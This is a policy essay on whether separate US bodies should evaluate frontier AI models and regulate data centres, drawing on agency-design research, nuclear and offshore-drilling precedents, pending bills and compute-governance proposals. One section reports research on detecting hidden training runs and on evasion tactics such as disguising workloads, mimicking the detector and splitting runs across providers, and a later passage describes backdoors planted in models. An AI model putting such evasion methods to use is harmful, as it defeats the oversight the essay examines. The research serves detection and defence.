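The imagined data centre in Ohio would harm people mainly because of its location. Neighbours would hear its fans and generators at night. It might draw on the same water supply as nearby farms, and the lines and substations it needs could raise other customers' electricity bills. The power plants that serve it would emit carbon dioxide and other pollutants. Any large data centre can cause these problems, whatever its tenant uses it for.

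A frontier model trained in a township's data centre could help someone attack a hospital's network in another country. The hospital's patients would have no say at the township's hearings, and people living near the data centre have no more at stake in the model's hacking ability than anyone else does.

Solving one problem also does not solve the other. A data-centre operator could recycle its water, pay for its own substation and run on solar power and batteries, and its tenant could still train a dangerous model. A noisy, polluting data centre might be used only for weather forecasting. The essayist Nat Purser warns against conflating the two questions, and the law mostly treats them separately. A zoning board that refused a permit because of a model's cyber ability would risk a lawsuit, and CAISI's staff have no special expertise in groundwater or generator noise.

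None of this rules out a large agency with two departments. The argument against this comes from research on how agencies with more than one goal behave.

### Why agencies neglect some of their goals

Eric Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) applies the economics of delegation to American federal agencies. Congress hands a task to an agency because it lacks the time or expertise to do it, then rewards or punishes the agency through budgets, hearings and changes to its powers. An agency with several goals divides its effort according to whether progress on one goal makes another easier or harder to reach, and how well Congress can measure the results. Biber concludes that agencies do too little about goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with easily measured ones.

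A small calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how strong this pull can be. An agency has 100 hours to divide between permits and model tests. Each task yields results in proportion to the square root of the hours spent on it, and Congress cares equally about both, so the best split is 50 hours each. But Congress can see 80% of what the agency achieves on permits and only 10% of what it achieves on tests, and it rewards what it sees. The agency then earns the most credit by maximising

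0.8√h₁ + 0.1√h₂, where h₁ + h₂ = 100,

which means spending about 98.5 hours on permits and 1.5 on tests. Real officials have consciences and professional pride, so the actual effect would be weaker.

Biber argues that the distortion can appear even in an agency that is neither lazy nor captured by industry. Its officials may want exactly what Congress wants, but Congress can't be sure of that and has to judge them by results it can observe. An agency could in principle avoid the distortion by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because an agency's history and the training of its staff shape what information it seeks.

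Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which had to both produce timber and protect wild land. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened areas it had closed to logging. Partly in response, Congress passed the Wilderness Act of 1964 and reserved decisions about wilderness areas for itself.

A combined AI agency could easily develop the same habit. Anyone can count the permits it issues and the months applicants wait. If its testers miss a dangerous ability in a model, the error may stay hidden until someone uses that ability. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, points out that testers have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, or even cyber and biological capability.

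A combined agency could instead neglect data-centre regulation. If most of its staff were machine-learning researchers and its director had to answer questions from Congress about superintelligence, it might fall behind on generator inspections. In either case, separation gives the neglected function its own budget and head.

Separating the regulators also has a practical advantage because model testing is voluntary. A company would hesitate to give an agency access to an unreleased model if the same agency might fine it for diesel emissions at its data centres. Vigorous enforcement against data centres would then make model testing harder, so the two jobs would be what Biber calls substitutes.

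Biber doesn't recommend splitting agencies as a general solution. Every federal agency keeps some secondary duties, such as answering requests for public records, and some goals are too closely linked to separate. Biber calls it "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because they would have to negotiate over every acre or answer to a coordinating agency that would face the original problem.

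Model evaluation and data-centre regulation are mostly separate tasks. CAISI completed its report on GLM-5.2 without asking about any data centre's power supply. Security is the main exception, because the same locks and network defences protect both the building and the model weights stored in it.

### Two agencies that failed and were broken up

The best-known American precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both encouraging a commercial nuclear power industry and keeping that industry safe. By the early 1970s critics, including engineers at the commission's own laboratories, accused it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems so that reactor construction could continue. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and, as Biber recounts, put research and development into what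 became the Department of Energy.

The new safety commission took over many of the old one's regulatory staff and rules. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and President Carter appointed a panel under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The panel found signs that the old commission's promotional outlook still influenced the regulator after four years of formal independence. It concluded that the commission, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

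The regulator became much stricter after the accident, and critics eventually complained that it was too strict. In 2024 Congress ordered it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. People blame a safety agency for accidents but rarely for reactors that never get built, so separation can replace a bias towards leniency with a bias towards caution.

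The Minerals Management Service had a similar mixture of duties. The Interior Department set it up in 1982 to lease offshore tracts to oil companies, collect the royalties and regulate the safety of drilling. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig and killed 11 workers. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the service split into a bureau for leasing, a bureau for safety and environmental enforcement, and an office for collecting revenue. He wanted to keep the pursuit of leases and revenue from weakening safety inspections.

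The department also wrote stricter rules on well design and made operators adopt formal safety-management systems. It's hard to say how much credit the new structure deserves, because the disaster had created the political will for tougher rules. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that restructuring had still not fixed long-standing weaknesses in the safety bureau's investigations and enforcement. In 2019, under the Trump administration, the separate safety bureau loosened the main rule on well control.

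In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), Christopher Carrigan questions whether structure caused such failures. He challenges commentators' explanation that competing missions had undermined the regulators blamed for the American financial crisis, the Gulf spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan.

The history of the Minerals Management Service gives some reason to doubt the case for separation. Its royalty collectors and offshore regulators already worked in different divisions and cities, so the reform partly formalised a separation that already existed. Politicians in both parties also wanted more offshore oil, and a separate safety bureau would have felt the same pressure. President Obama had announced plans to open new waters to drilling three weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

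*Clarity or collaboration* (2017), a journal article in which Carrigan builds a formal model of the choice between one agency and two, finds that uncertainty about which goal comes first harms an agency's performance. But one agency with competing missions can still do better than two if the tasks behind those missions need coordination. In the model, coordination becomes more important in the cases where the uncertainty does the most damage. The decision to split therefore depends on how closely the two groups of staff need to work together, which a list of past scandals can't show.

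### Promotion and safety

Both break-ups separated promoting an industry from policing its safety. Those goals conflict because an official who gets credit for new reactors or new leases loses out when an inspector stops work. Model testers have no similar stake in whether a county limits the hours of a backup generator. They and county inspectors both do protective work, and they compete mainly for money and attention. The precedents therefore give only weak support for separating model evaluation from facility regulation, and people who cite them have to rely on the more general argument about measurement.

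The precedents apply much more directly to conflicts within each function. Executive Order 14318 gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which exists to limit pollution, a part in speeding up data-centre construction. In model evaluation, a bill now circulating in Congress would give CAISI the job of both measuring national security risks from AI and speeding up AI adoption. Concerns about repeating the history of the Atomic Energy Commission apply first to these two mandates.

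Chemical plants are a closer comparison. Since the early 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency has protected the people and land around American plants, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has protected the workers inside them. Neither agency has the job of promoting the chemical industry. They sometimes regulate the same tank, but they have different laws, inspectors and constituencies.

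### How current American proposals draw the line

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft, would give CAISI both jobs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on June 4, 2026 to collect comments. Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies.

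The draft would make a single body, CAISI, responsible for model oversight. It would establish CAISI by statute within the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and direct it to evaluate American and foreign AI systems. The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier-model developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor licensed by CAISI. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. CAISI's statute would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

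Elsewhere in the draft, data centres are mostly subjects for study. The GAO would look for federal infrastructure and energy rules that "unduly burden" AI. It would also review liquid cooling, which carries heat away from chips more efficiently than air does, and send its findings to the Energy Department. Another GAO report would cover the security of model weights. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the sponsors' guide from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists no new duty specifically for data-centre operators.

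The separation is less clear for security. CAISI would support voluntary guidelines on data-centre security and on security mechanisms built into chips. It would also receive the reports that developers must file within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident", which includes the theft of a frontier model's weights. CAISI could therefore receive a report about a break-in at the Ohio data centre, but it would have no power to order better security there.

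The draft also separates the functions by level of government. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development here means what a developer does before release, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this wording could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

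Laws of general applicability would survive, so Ohio could still enforce its zoning rules and air permits. A state cap on a data centre's water use should also survive, because it doesn't regulate model development. But a state probably couldn't make a building permit depend on a safety review of the model the tenant plans to train, since that would regulate model development indirectly.

One practical reason for this arrangement is that a data centre stands in one state, while people in every state may use the model trained there. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, complained of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". That objection is much weaker against fifty sets of rules on noise and groundwater, because local conditions differ.

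President Trump had made a similar distinction six months earlier in his executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state AI laws but leave several kinds in place, including those on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms". The word "compute" may make the exception wide enough to protect a state rule that requires owners of large clusters to report them.

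The exception is narrower in other ways. It limits only what the two advisers may propose to Congress, and does not bind the Justice Department task force that the same order set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The clause on permitting also leaves room for a federal law that speeds up approvals for data centres along with other construction. The president may also have made the exception for political reasons that have little to do with regulatory design, since voters of both parties blame data centres for higher electricity bills.

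In July the sponsors of the House draft took the separation further by introducing the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the act moves the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports for large developers into a separate bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

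### Sharing information between separate bodies

The main objection to separate regulators is that each may lack facts the other has. An evaluator would like to know that a developer has rented a very large new cluster, because a more capable model may follow. A security inspector would like to know which data centre holds a model that foreign spies would want to steal.

Central bankers have long argued about the same problem. According to Carrigan, defenders of the US Federal Reserve's role in supervising banks said that direct contact with banks gave it valuable data for setting monetary policy and deciding when to lend in a crisis. Opponents pointed to the large banks that had failed under its supervision. In 2010 Congress let the Federal Reserve keep the role.

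An accident in the chemical industry shows how serious it can be when one government office lacks information that another holds. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. Its owner had told a state agency that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, which can explode in a fire. But the Department of Homeland Security, which then ran a federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals, didn't know the programme covered the depot.

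President Obama responded by ordering the agencies to share data and coordinate their inspections, but left them separate. Defenders of separate AI regulators would also require them to coordinate. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) treats coordination as an inevitable challenge whenever Congress divides a field among agencies.

Biber describes several ways for one agency to influence another without absorbing it. They range from commenting on the other agency's decisions, which relies on persuasion, to blocking them, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Stronger powers better protect the goal the other agency neglects, but they bring more delay and litigation. CAISI could, for example, advise BIS on the security conditions in a chip export licence without taking over the licensing.

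Sharing information still needs legal permission, and the House draft would restrict it. Information that a company gives CAISI for its testing and standards work would be exempt from public-records requests, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. This restriction is meant to let developers speak more freely, without fear that their answers will be used in an enforcement case. But it would also block some of the sharing that the reply to the objection depends on. A narrower version could let CAISI tell security inspectors which sites hold the most dangerous model weights, while still keeping test results out of permit hearings and fines.

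## The case for using data-centre oversight to support model evaluation

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if it knows that the model exists and the developer agrees to share it. Some researchers think oversight of data centres could help with both problems. They accept that model evaluation and facility regulation are different jobs but want to link them. Under their proposal, the companies that run data centres would tell the government about very large training runs and limit a developer's access to chips if its model failed a safety test.

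Two papers from early 2024, both with Lennart Heim as a lead author, make this case. Sastry and colleagues explain why hardware is a good point of control for governments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assigns most of the practical work to compute providers, the companies that own computing clusters and rent them out.

### Why start with chips

Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to regulate. They are detectable in large numbers, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them in a building that draws a lot of power. They are excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell them and a data centre can lock a user out. They are quantifiable, because an official can estimate how much computation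 is possible from the number of chips and the hours they run. Very few companies can make them. The most advanced chips depend on printing machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and most come from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

The paper argues that these properties can strengthen three "capacities" of government. One is visibility, the ability to see who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require reports from cloud companies and developers, set up an international registry of AI chips, or monitor the jobs running on the chips without reading the data. Visibility matters most to an evaluator, who could learn about a model while the developer is still training it.

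Allocation means influencing who gets computing power and for what purpose. A government might subsidise chips for beneficial research, spread them more evenly between countries, or try to change the overall pace of AI progress. This has less to do with evaluation, although a testing body needs its own chips and public money could pay for them.

Some of the paper's ideas would enforce rules by building limits into the hardware. Manufacturers could restrict how chips communicate with each other so that nobody could join too many of them into one training cluster. Another design would let a risky training run go ahead only if several parties approved it. If one of those parties were an evaluator, its findings would affect whether the run went ahead, even if the developer wanted to ignore them.

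The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable, and they say some still need basic research. They also recommend excluding small-scale computing from such measures. That would protect ordinary users, but evaluators would still have to find some dangerous models by other means, because a specialised model can be dangerous even if its developer trained it on few chips.

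### Four roles for compute providers

Governments require banks to check who their customers are, keep records and help stop illegal payments, because banks see transactions that officials don't. Heim and colleagues think compute providers could do the same for AI. One provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator would need to deal with only a few providers. It could also ignore most of their customers, whose computing jobs are far too small to produce a frontier model. The paper proposes four roles for compute providers.

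| Role | What the provider would do | What the paper judged feasible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect the buildings, hardware and networks that hold a model's weights | Protection against opportunistic attackers, but not against state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Store customer details and usage data, and hand them over when the law requires it | Highly feasible, since providers already keep such records for billing and maintenance |
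| Verifier | Check who the customer is, what kind of job it is running and how much computation the job uses | Likely feasible for very large jobs, but checking a customer's training data would mean looking at confidential files |
| Enforcer | Refuse, slow down or stop a customer's access to chips | Easy for a whole account, but not yet possible for one particular model without inspecting code or data |

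A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim, rather than only storing the information it already collects, as a record keeper does. In one of the paper's examples, a company says it used its chips to train several small models, which it may not have to report. The provider checks whether the usage fits that claim or looks more like one large training run.

### From a rented cluster to a failed evaluation

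The imagined AI company in Ohio, which rents about 80,000 chips to train a frontier model, illustrates how these roles would fit together. The data-centre operator is the compute provider. Some steps in the process are existing law, while others are proposals or depend on unconfirmed assumptions.

The operator first establishes who the customer is and who ultimately owns it. For American customers this is a proposal, since no general federal rule requires it. Existing export law still gives the operator a reason to ask. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* explains that Americans who support AI training for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries may break export rules, even if the customer reaches the chips through another company's cloud. BIS also warns companies against "self-blinding", or choosing not to find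 out.

Next, the operator works out how much computation the company is using, a step Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting". The operator already counts chips and hours to prepare its bills, although no law requires it to do so for AI oversight. Renting 80,000 chips for 36 days comes to about 69 million chip-hours. That would allow 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations at the chips' top speed, or about 10²⁶ at 40% of top speed. The result is an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because the company may have divided the chips among several jobs.

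A data-centre operator uses workload classification, which means identifying the kind of job from outward signs. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy. The chips exchange data in regular patterns, and little of the traffic goes to the internet. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often collect such information already to improve their services.

Under the paper's suggested procedure, a provider would list the clusters it offers large enough for frontier training and collect examples of known jobs on them. Customers would declare what they planned to run. Software would compare each declaration with the observed pattern, and staff would investigate unclear cases. It is still an assumption that this would work reliably on a cluster as large as the one in Ohio.

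Under the proposal, the operator would then report the training run to the government, but current American law hinders this. The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) says that companies generally may not give customers' content or records to the government, so a cloud company that reports a suspicious customer takes a legal risk. European Union law already requires the developer of a very large model to notify the Commission, but it does not place this duty on the data centre.

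After receiving the report, CAISI asks the company for the model. If the report arrives in the first week of training, CAISI has about a month to prepare its tests and negotiate access. Under existing law, the company can still refuse. Heim and colleagues propose making refusal harder in the United States by requiring government approval for large training runs or for the release of the finished models. That approval could depend on an evaluation.

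Even if CAISI gets the model and finds that it is very good at cyberattacks, CAISI has set no pass mark for the model to fail. A developer can also still release a model that crosses the NSA's threshold.

In the last step, the government tells the operator to limit the company's access to the chips. The operator is technically able to close the company's account, and their contract may allow it. Letting the government order this because an American developer's model failed a test is still a proposal, and Heim and colleagues say it would require new legal authority.

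Such an order might also come too late, because the company could have copied the finished weights to another data centre before the test results arrived. Losing the cluster would make it harder for the company to train the next model or serve millions of users, but it would still have the model that failed. An evaluator would have more influence if it tested early versions while the company still needed the cluster to finish training.

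### Can a provider recognise a training run?

When Heim and colleagues wrote their paper, some of the best evidence came from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers used data from these jobs to build software that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that such results might not carry over to commercial data centres, because researchers in these studies had mostly created the jobs themselves and had used only a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead a provider to report an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues nevertheless thought that providers with large AI clusters probably had the expertise to solve these problems.

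Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when someone tries to hide a training run. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Some runs trained models, some used finished models, and others did unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their software could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a chip was training a model, without access to the model or its data.

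Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evaders and defenders over five rounds, disguising training by mixing it with other work or adding idle time, then retraining the software on those disguises. In the last round, the evader could study the software. One tactic was to run a copy of it and switch to innocent work whenever the copy showed signs of detecting the training. Tactics that relied on studying the software escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After more retraining, the software caught every disguise it had seen before, and between 43% and 87% of attempts that used an unfamiliar tactic of this type.

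A developer trying to evade oversight is at a disadvantage because training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. The developer can spread the extra work out but can't avoid it, and spreading it out would make a frontier training run very slow or expensive.

The results do not yet show that the method would work at a site like the one in Ohio. The largest machine in the experiments had eight chips, and the method works only if the chips' readings are genuine. A customer who rents the chips may be unable to forge the readings, but a company that owns the hardware might be able to. Rahman and Tajdari say that chips would need built-in protection against tampering.

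In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for signs of training in the electricity entering the building, so that detection wouldn't require trusting the operator at all. During training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings.

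Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, it also meant that a model needed 93% to 267% more computation to learn as much.

These figures come from simulated power readings. In the simulation, the main job took 90% of the computing load's peak power, and one training run among many unrelated jobs would probably be harder to detect. The method recognises a rhythm in the power supply, so any other job with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

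False alarms could be a serious problem because undeclared training runs are likely to be rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training runs. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. If those rates applied to whole jobs, it would flag about 20 undeclared training runs and 30 other jobs. The results might be better in practice, since the researchers measured these rates on 30-second samples and a provider could observe a job for weeks. Even so, a flag would justify questioning the customer but not immediately cutting off their access.

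### Objections to the scheme

Many leading developers own their data centres or have financial ties to their cloud provider. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, as Anthropic had to Amazon. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, dominate the $600 billion cloud computing market. A provider that profits from a model has little reason to report it, and a developer that owns its cluster would have to report on itself.

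Heim and colleagues accept that such companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They would extend the rules to a company's use of its own chips and add spot checks, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers. Officials could also compare a company's reports with a registry of chip sales. These measures would make lying riskier but would turn a cheap scheme based on billing records into a much larger inspection system.

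An outside power meter may work better for developers that own their data centres, because the regulator can control it. The method Kimpson and colleagues tested needs at least two readings a second. A utility's billing meter typically records electricity use every 15 minutes, so the regulator would need the right to install its own equipment.

Privacy is another concern. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme relies mainly on information providers already hold and would cover only a few companies with very large computing jobs. They also suggest that providers could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would better protect customers' privacy but make the scheme less useful to evaluators, who also want to know about frontier models that companies are training lawfully.

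A provider could reveal a valuable secret without seeing any data, just by reporting when a company started training and how many chips it was using. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of regulating compute. Foreign customers may also worry about American intelligence agencies. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used surveillance law in 2022 to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts.

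Hardware may eventually ease this conflict. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "confidential computing", which lets a customer prove specific facts about a job without revealing its code or data. In an example from Heim and colleagues, a developer could prove that it had run a particular safety test and obtained a particular score. This would be especially useful to evaluators, who must otherwise repeat the test or trust the developer's account. In 2024, nobody had fully tested the technique for this purpose in commercial data centres.

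A developer could also try to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run between providers. The company in Ohio could train for 18 days, move the half-finished model to another provider's similar cluster, and continue for another 18. Each provider would see only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Some bank customers similarly break up a large payment to avoid an automatic report.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers measure the speed of computation as well as the total. Each cluster in this example is fast enough for a frontier training run, even though neither completes one. Providers would also need a way to share information and recognise the same customer under different names. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and advises assuming that all of a provider's customers might be working for one organisation. Rahman and Tajdari point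 out that these measures help only if each provider can recognise training on its own chips.

Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues discuss discouraging this by allowing sales of advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight. They acknowledge that this could hurt the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the United States and its partners led in chip-making.

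The last objection is that cloud companies would become a private police force. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already require banks to block illegal payments and airlines to refuse certain passengers. They want formal rules for when a developer loses access to chips, a clear division of authority between government and industry, and a process for appeals. Those safeguards answer much of the objection, because a public body would make the decision and the provider would only carry it out.

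But the paper also encourages providers to add AI safety conditions to their own contracts and enforce them without waiting for a regulator. This is harder to defend, since the largest cloud companies compete with some of their customers in AI. A provider could use a vague safety rule to cut off a rival, and the rival might have nobody to appeal to.

### What became of the proposal in the United States

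The American know-your-customer rule for cloud services began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, an order on foreigners who rent American servers to carry out cyberattacks. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the rule to AI, so that providers would report foreign customers who used their services to train very large models.

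The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed in January 2024, would have combined the two aims by requiring American providers to check their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Heim and colleagues preferred a narrower approach that would cover only customers who use enough computation to develop or run frontier AI.

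The government never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and with it the instruction to collect reports on AI training. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS later decided not to enforce, took another approach. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* shows that this rule added a warning sign to BIS's guidance for companies: a request for computing services to help train certain advanced models for a company headquartered in a restricted country.

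Congress has focused on whether foreign customers should be able to rent chips they can't buy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not treat cloud computing services as exports. The Act would let BIS regulate remote access directly, with licences and penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. According to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), the House had passed a similar bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

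The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't require anyone to report training runs or give model evaluators a role. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that it went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June, the national security advocacy group FDD Action was still arguing for the bill in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

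Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act the same month. It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to adversaries of the United States, which would remove part of the legal obstacle to reporting. Moolenaar said it would require companies to verify their users' identities, but Gottheimer's office describes only voluntary reporting. Like the FRONTIER Act, both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before January 2027.

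Like the two bills, the BIS rule of November 2026 is meant to keep computing power away from foreign rivals. Heim and colleagues also wanted oversight of frontier developers at home. If the AI company in Ohio is American and has no foreign customers or owners, neither the rule nor the bills would require its data-centre operator to tell CAISI about the training run.

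## The case for one office covering both

Separate bodies can work together only if somebody passes information between them. A single office would remove that step. If the officials who evaluate models also held the records on chips and clusters, they wouldn't have to wait for BIS, a utility or a cloud company to tell them that a new frontier model was coming.

In the Ohio example, such an office could open a file when the operator ordered its 80,000 chips. It would add the cluster's speed once the machines were running, and the tenant's name when the AI company signed its contract. It could use those entries to estimate when a frontier training run might finish, and book testers and secure servers for that time. Today CAISI knows only what the AI company chooses to share.

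Companies might also prefer a single office. A cooperative developer may now have to deal with CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury, CISA and BIS, and each extra agency that holds details of an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. A single office could have one set of confidentiality rules. Congress would also know whom to question after a mistake.

The most serious argument for one office is that two bodies can each leave a problem to the other. In 2012 the New England Compounding Center, a pharmacy in Massachusetts, shipped contaminated steroid injections to clinics across the United States. More than 750 people fell ill and more than 60 died. State boards oversaw pharmacies that mixed drugs for individual patients, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversaw manufacturers. The company was licensed as a pharmacy but operated as a manufacturer. Both regulators had received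 complaints about it for about a decade, and at a meeting in 2003 the FDA let the state take the lead. Congress responded in 2013 by creating a class of large compounding plants that register with the FDA and accept its inspections.

A similar failure would occur in AI if CAISI never asked to see a dangerous model because it expected BIS to report large clusters. BIS has no duty to look for clusters inside the United States. A single office covering both functions could still miss the model, but it couldn't assume that another office was responsible for finding it.

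### How the FDA combines the two jobs

The FDA is a precedent for a single office because it reviews drugs and inspects the plants that make them. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory, in animals and then in people, and sends the FDA the results with a description of how it will make the drug. Physicians, statisticians and chemists spend about ten months on a standard review. During that time, FDA investigators may visit the plant to check whether it can make the drug as described and whether its records support the company's data.

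The FDA assesses both the drug and the plant that makes it when deciding whether to approve an application. Federal law requires the FDA to refuse an application if the plant's methods, facilities and controls can't preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. A drug that worked well in trials can therefore be refused because of a dirty filling line. Inspectors return after approval, and if they find that the plant breaks manufacturing standards, the law treats its drugs as "adulterated", even if nobody has found a fault in the drugs.

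That rule makes sense because testing the product isn't enough. Laboratories destroy the vials they test for sterility, so they can test only a few from each batch. Suppose 1% of the vials in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20. The chance that it finds no contamination is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so the batch would pass about four times out of five. A regulator who wants every vial to be sterile has to look at how the plant makes them.

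Putting both jobs in one agency doesn't guarantee that its staff will share information. In 2004 the FDA approved a plant in Changzhou, China, as a source of the active ingredient in heparin, a blood thinner. It hadn't inspected the plant, because its staff had confused it with another with a similar name. In early 2008 contaminated heparin made with ingredients from Changzhou reached American patients, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The FDA's reviewers and investigators were separate staffs with separate databases.

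The FDA is also expensive, spending about $7 billion a year, nearly half of it from fees that companies pay. It can afford both doctors who read trial data and investigators who know how a sterile room should work, and it doesn't expect either group to do the other's job.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a drug plant, which makes a new batch every few days and can get any of them wrong, a developer trains a model once and then copies the file of weights. Anyone can check a copy by computing its hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file changes. An evaluator who has tested the weights can confirm that another data centre holds the same ones without visiting it. The settings and filters around the weights may differ, but an evaluator can detect this by testing the service customers use.

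The state of the building also has little effect on what the model learns. The same code and data would produce a very similar model in a clean, efficient data centre and in a badly run one. If the cooling fails, training stops or slows. Faulty chips can introduce calculation errors, but developers watch for these errors, which are much more likely to spoil a model than to give it a dangerous skill.

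A data centre's condition has little effect on how a model behaves, but its security has a large effect on who can use the model, because a thief could copy the weights from a poorly protected site.

One important exception is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. An intruder or insider could plant one by altering the training data or code, and evaluators may never try the trigger. Checking the process would then help, as it does with drugs, because tests of the finished product can miss the fault. But an inspector looking for a backdoor would need access logs, data records and a history of changes to the code. The developer holds most of these, and an inspector could not get the same information from an electricity meter or a building permit.

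The drug comparison therefore supports having one office evaluate a model and check the security of the places where the developer trains and stores it. It doesn't support giving that office authority over water, noise or grid connections, because these don't affect the model the way the filling line affects the drug.

### What Executive Order 14110 tried to collect

The American government first tried to bring both kinds of information together with President Biden's order of October 2023, which required the commerce secretary to collect reports on powerful models and on large clusters. The department gave the job to BIS. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to answer questions about industries that matter to national defence.

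Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected training and the weights from sophisticated attackers. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of each large cluster.

BIS began on January 26, 2024, with a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It then published a proposal for a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. The proposal kept the order's main thresholds of 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

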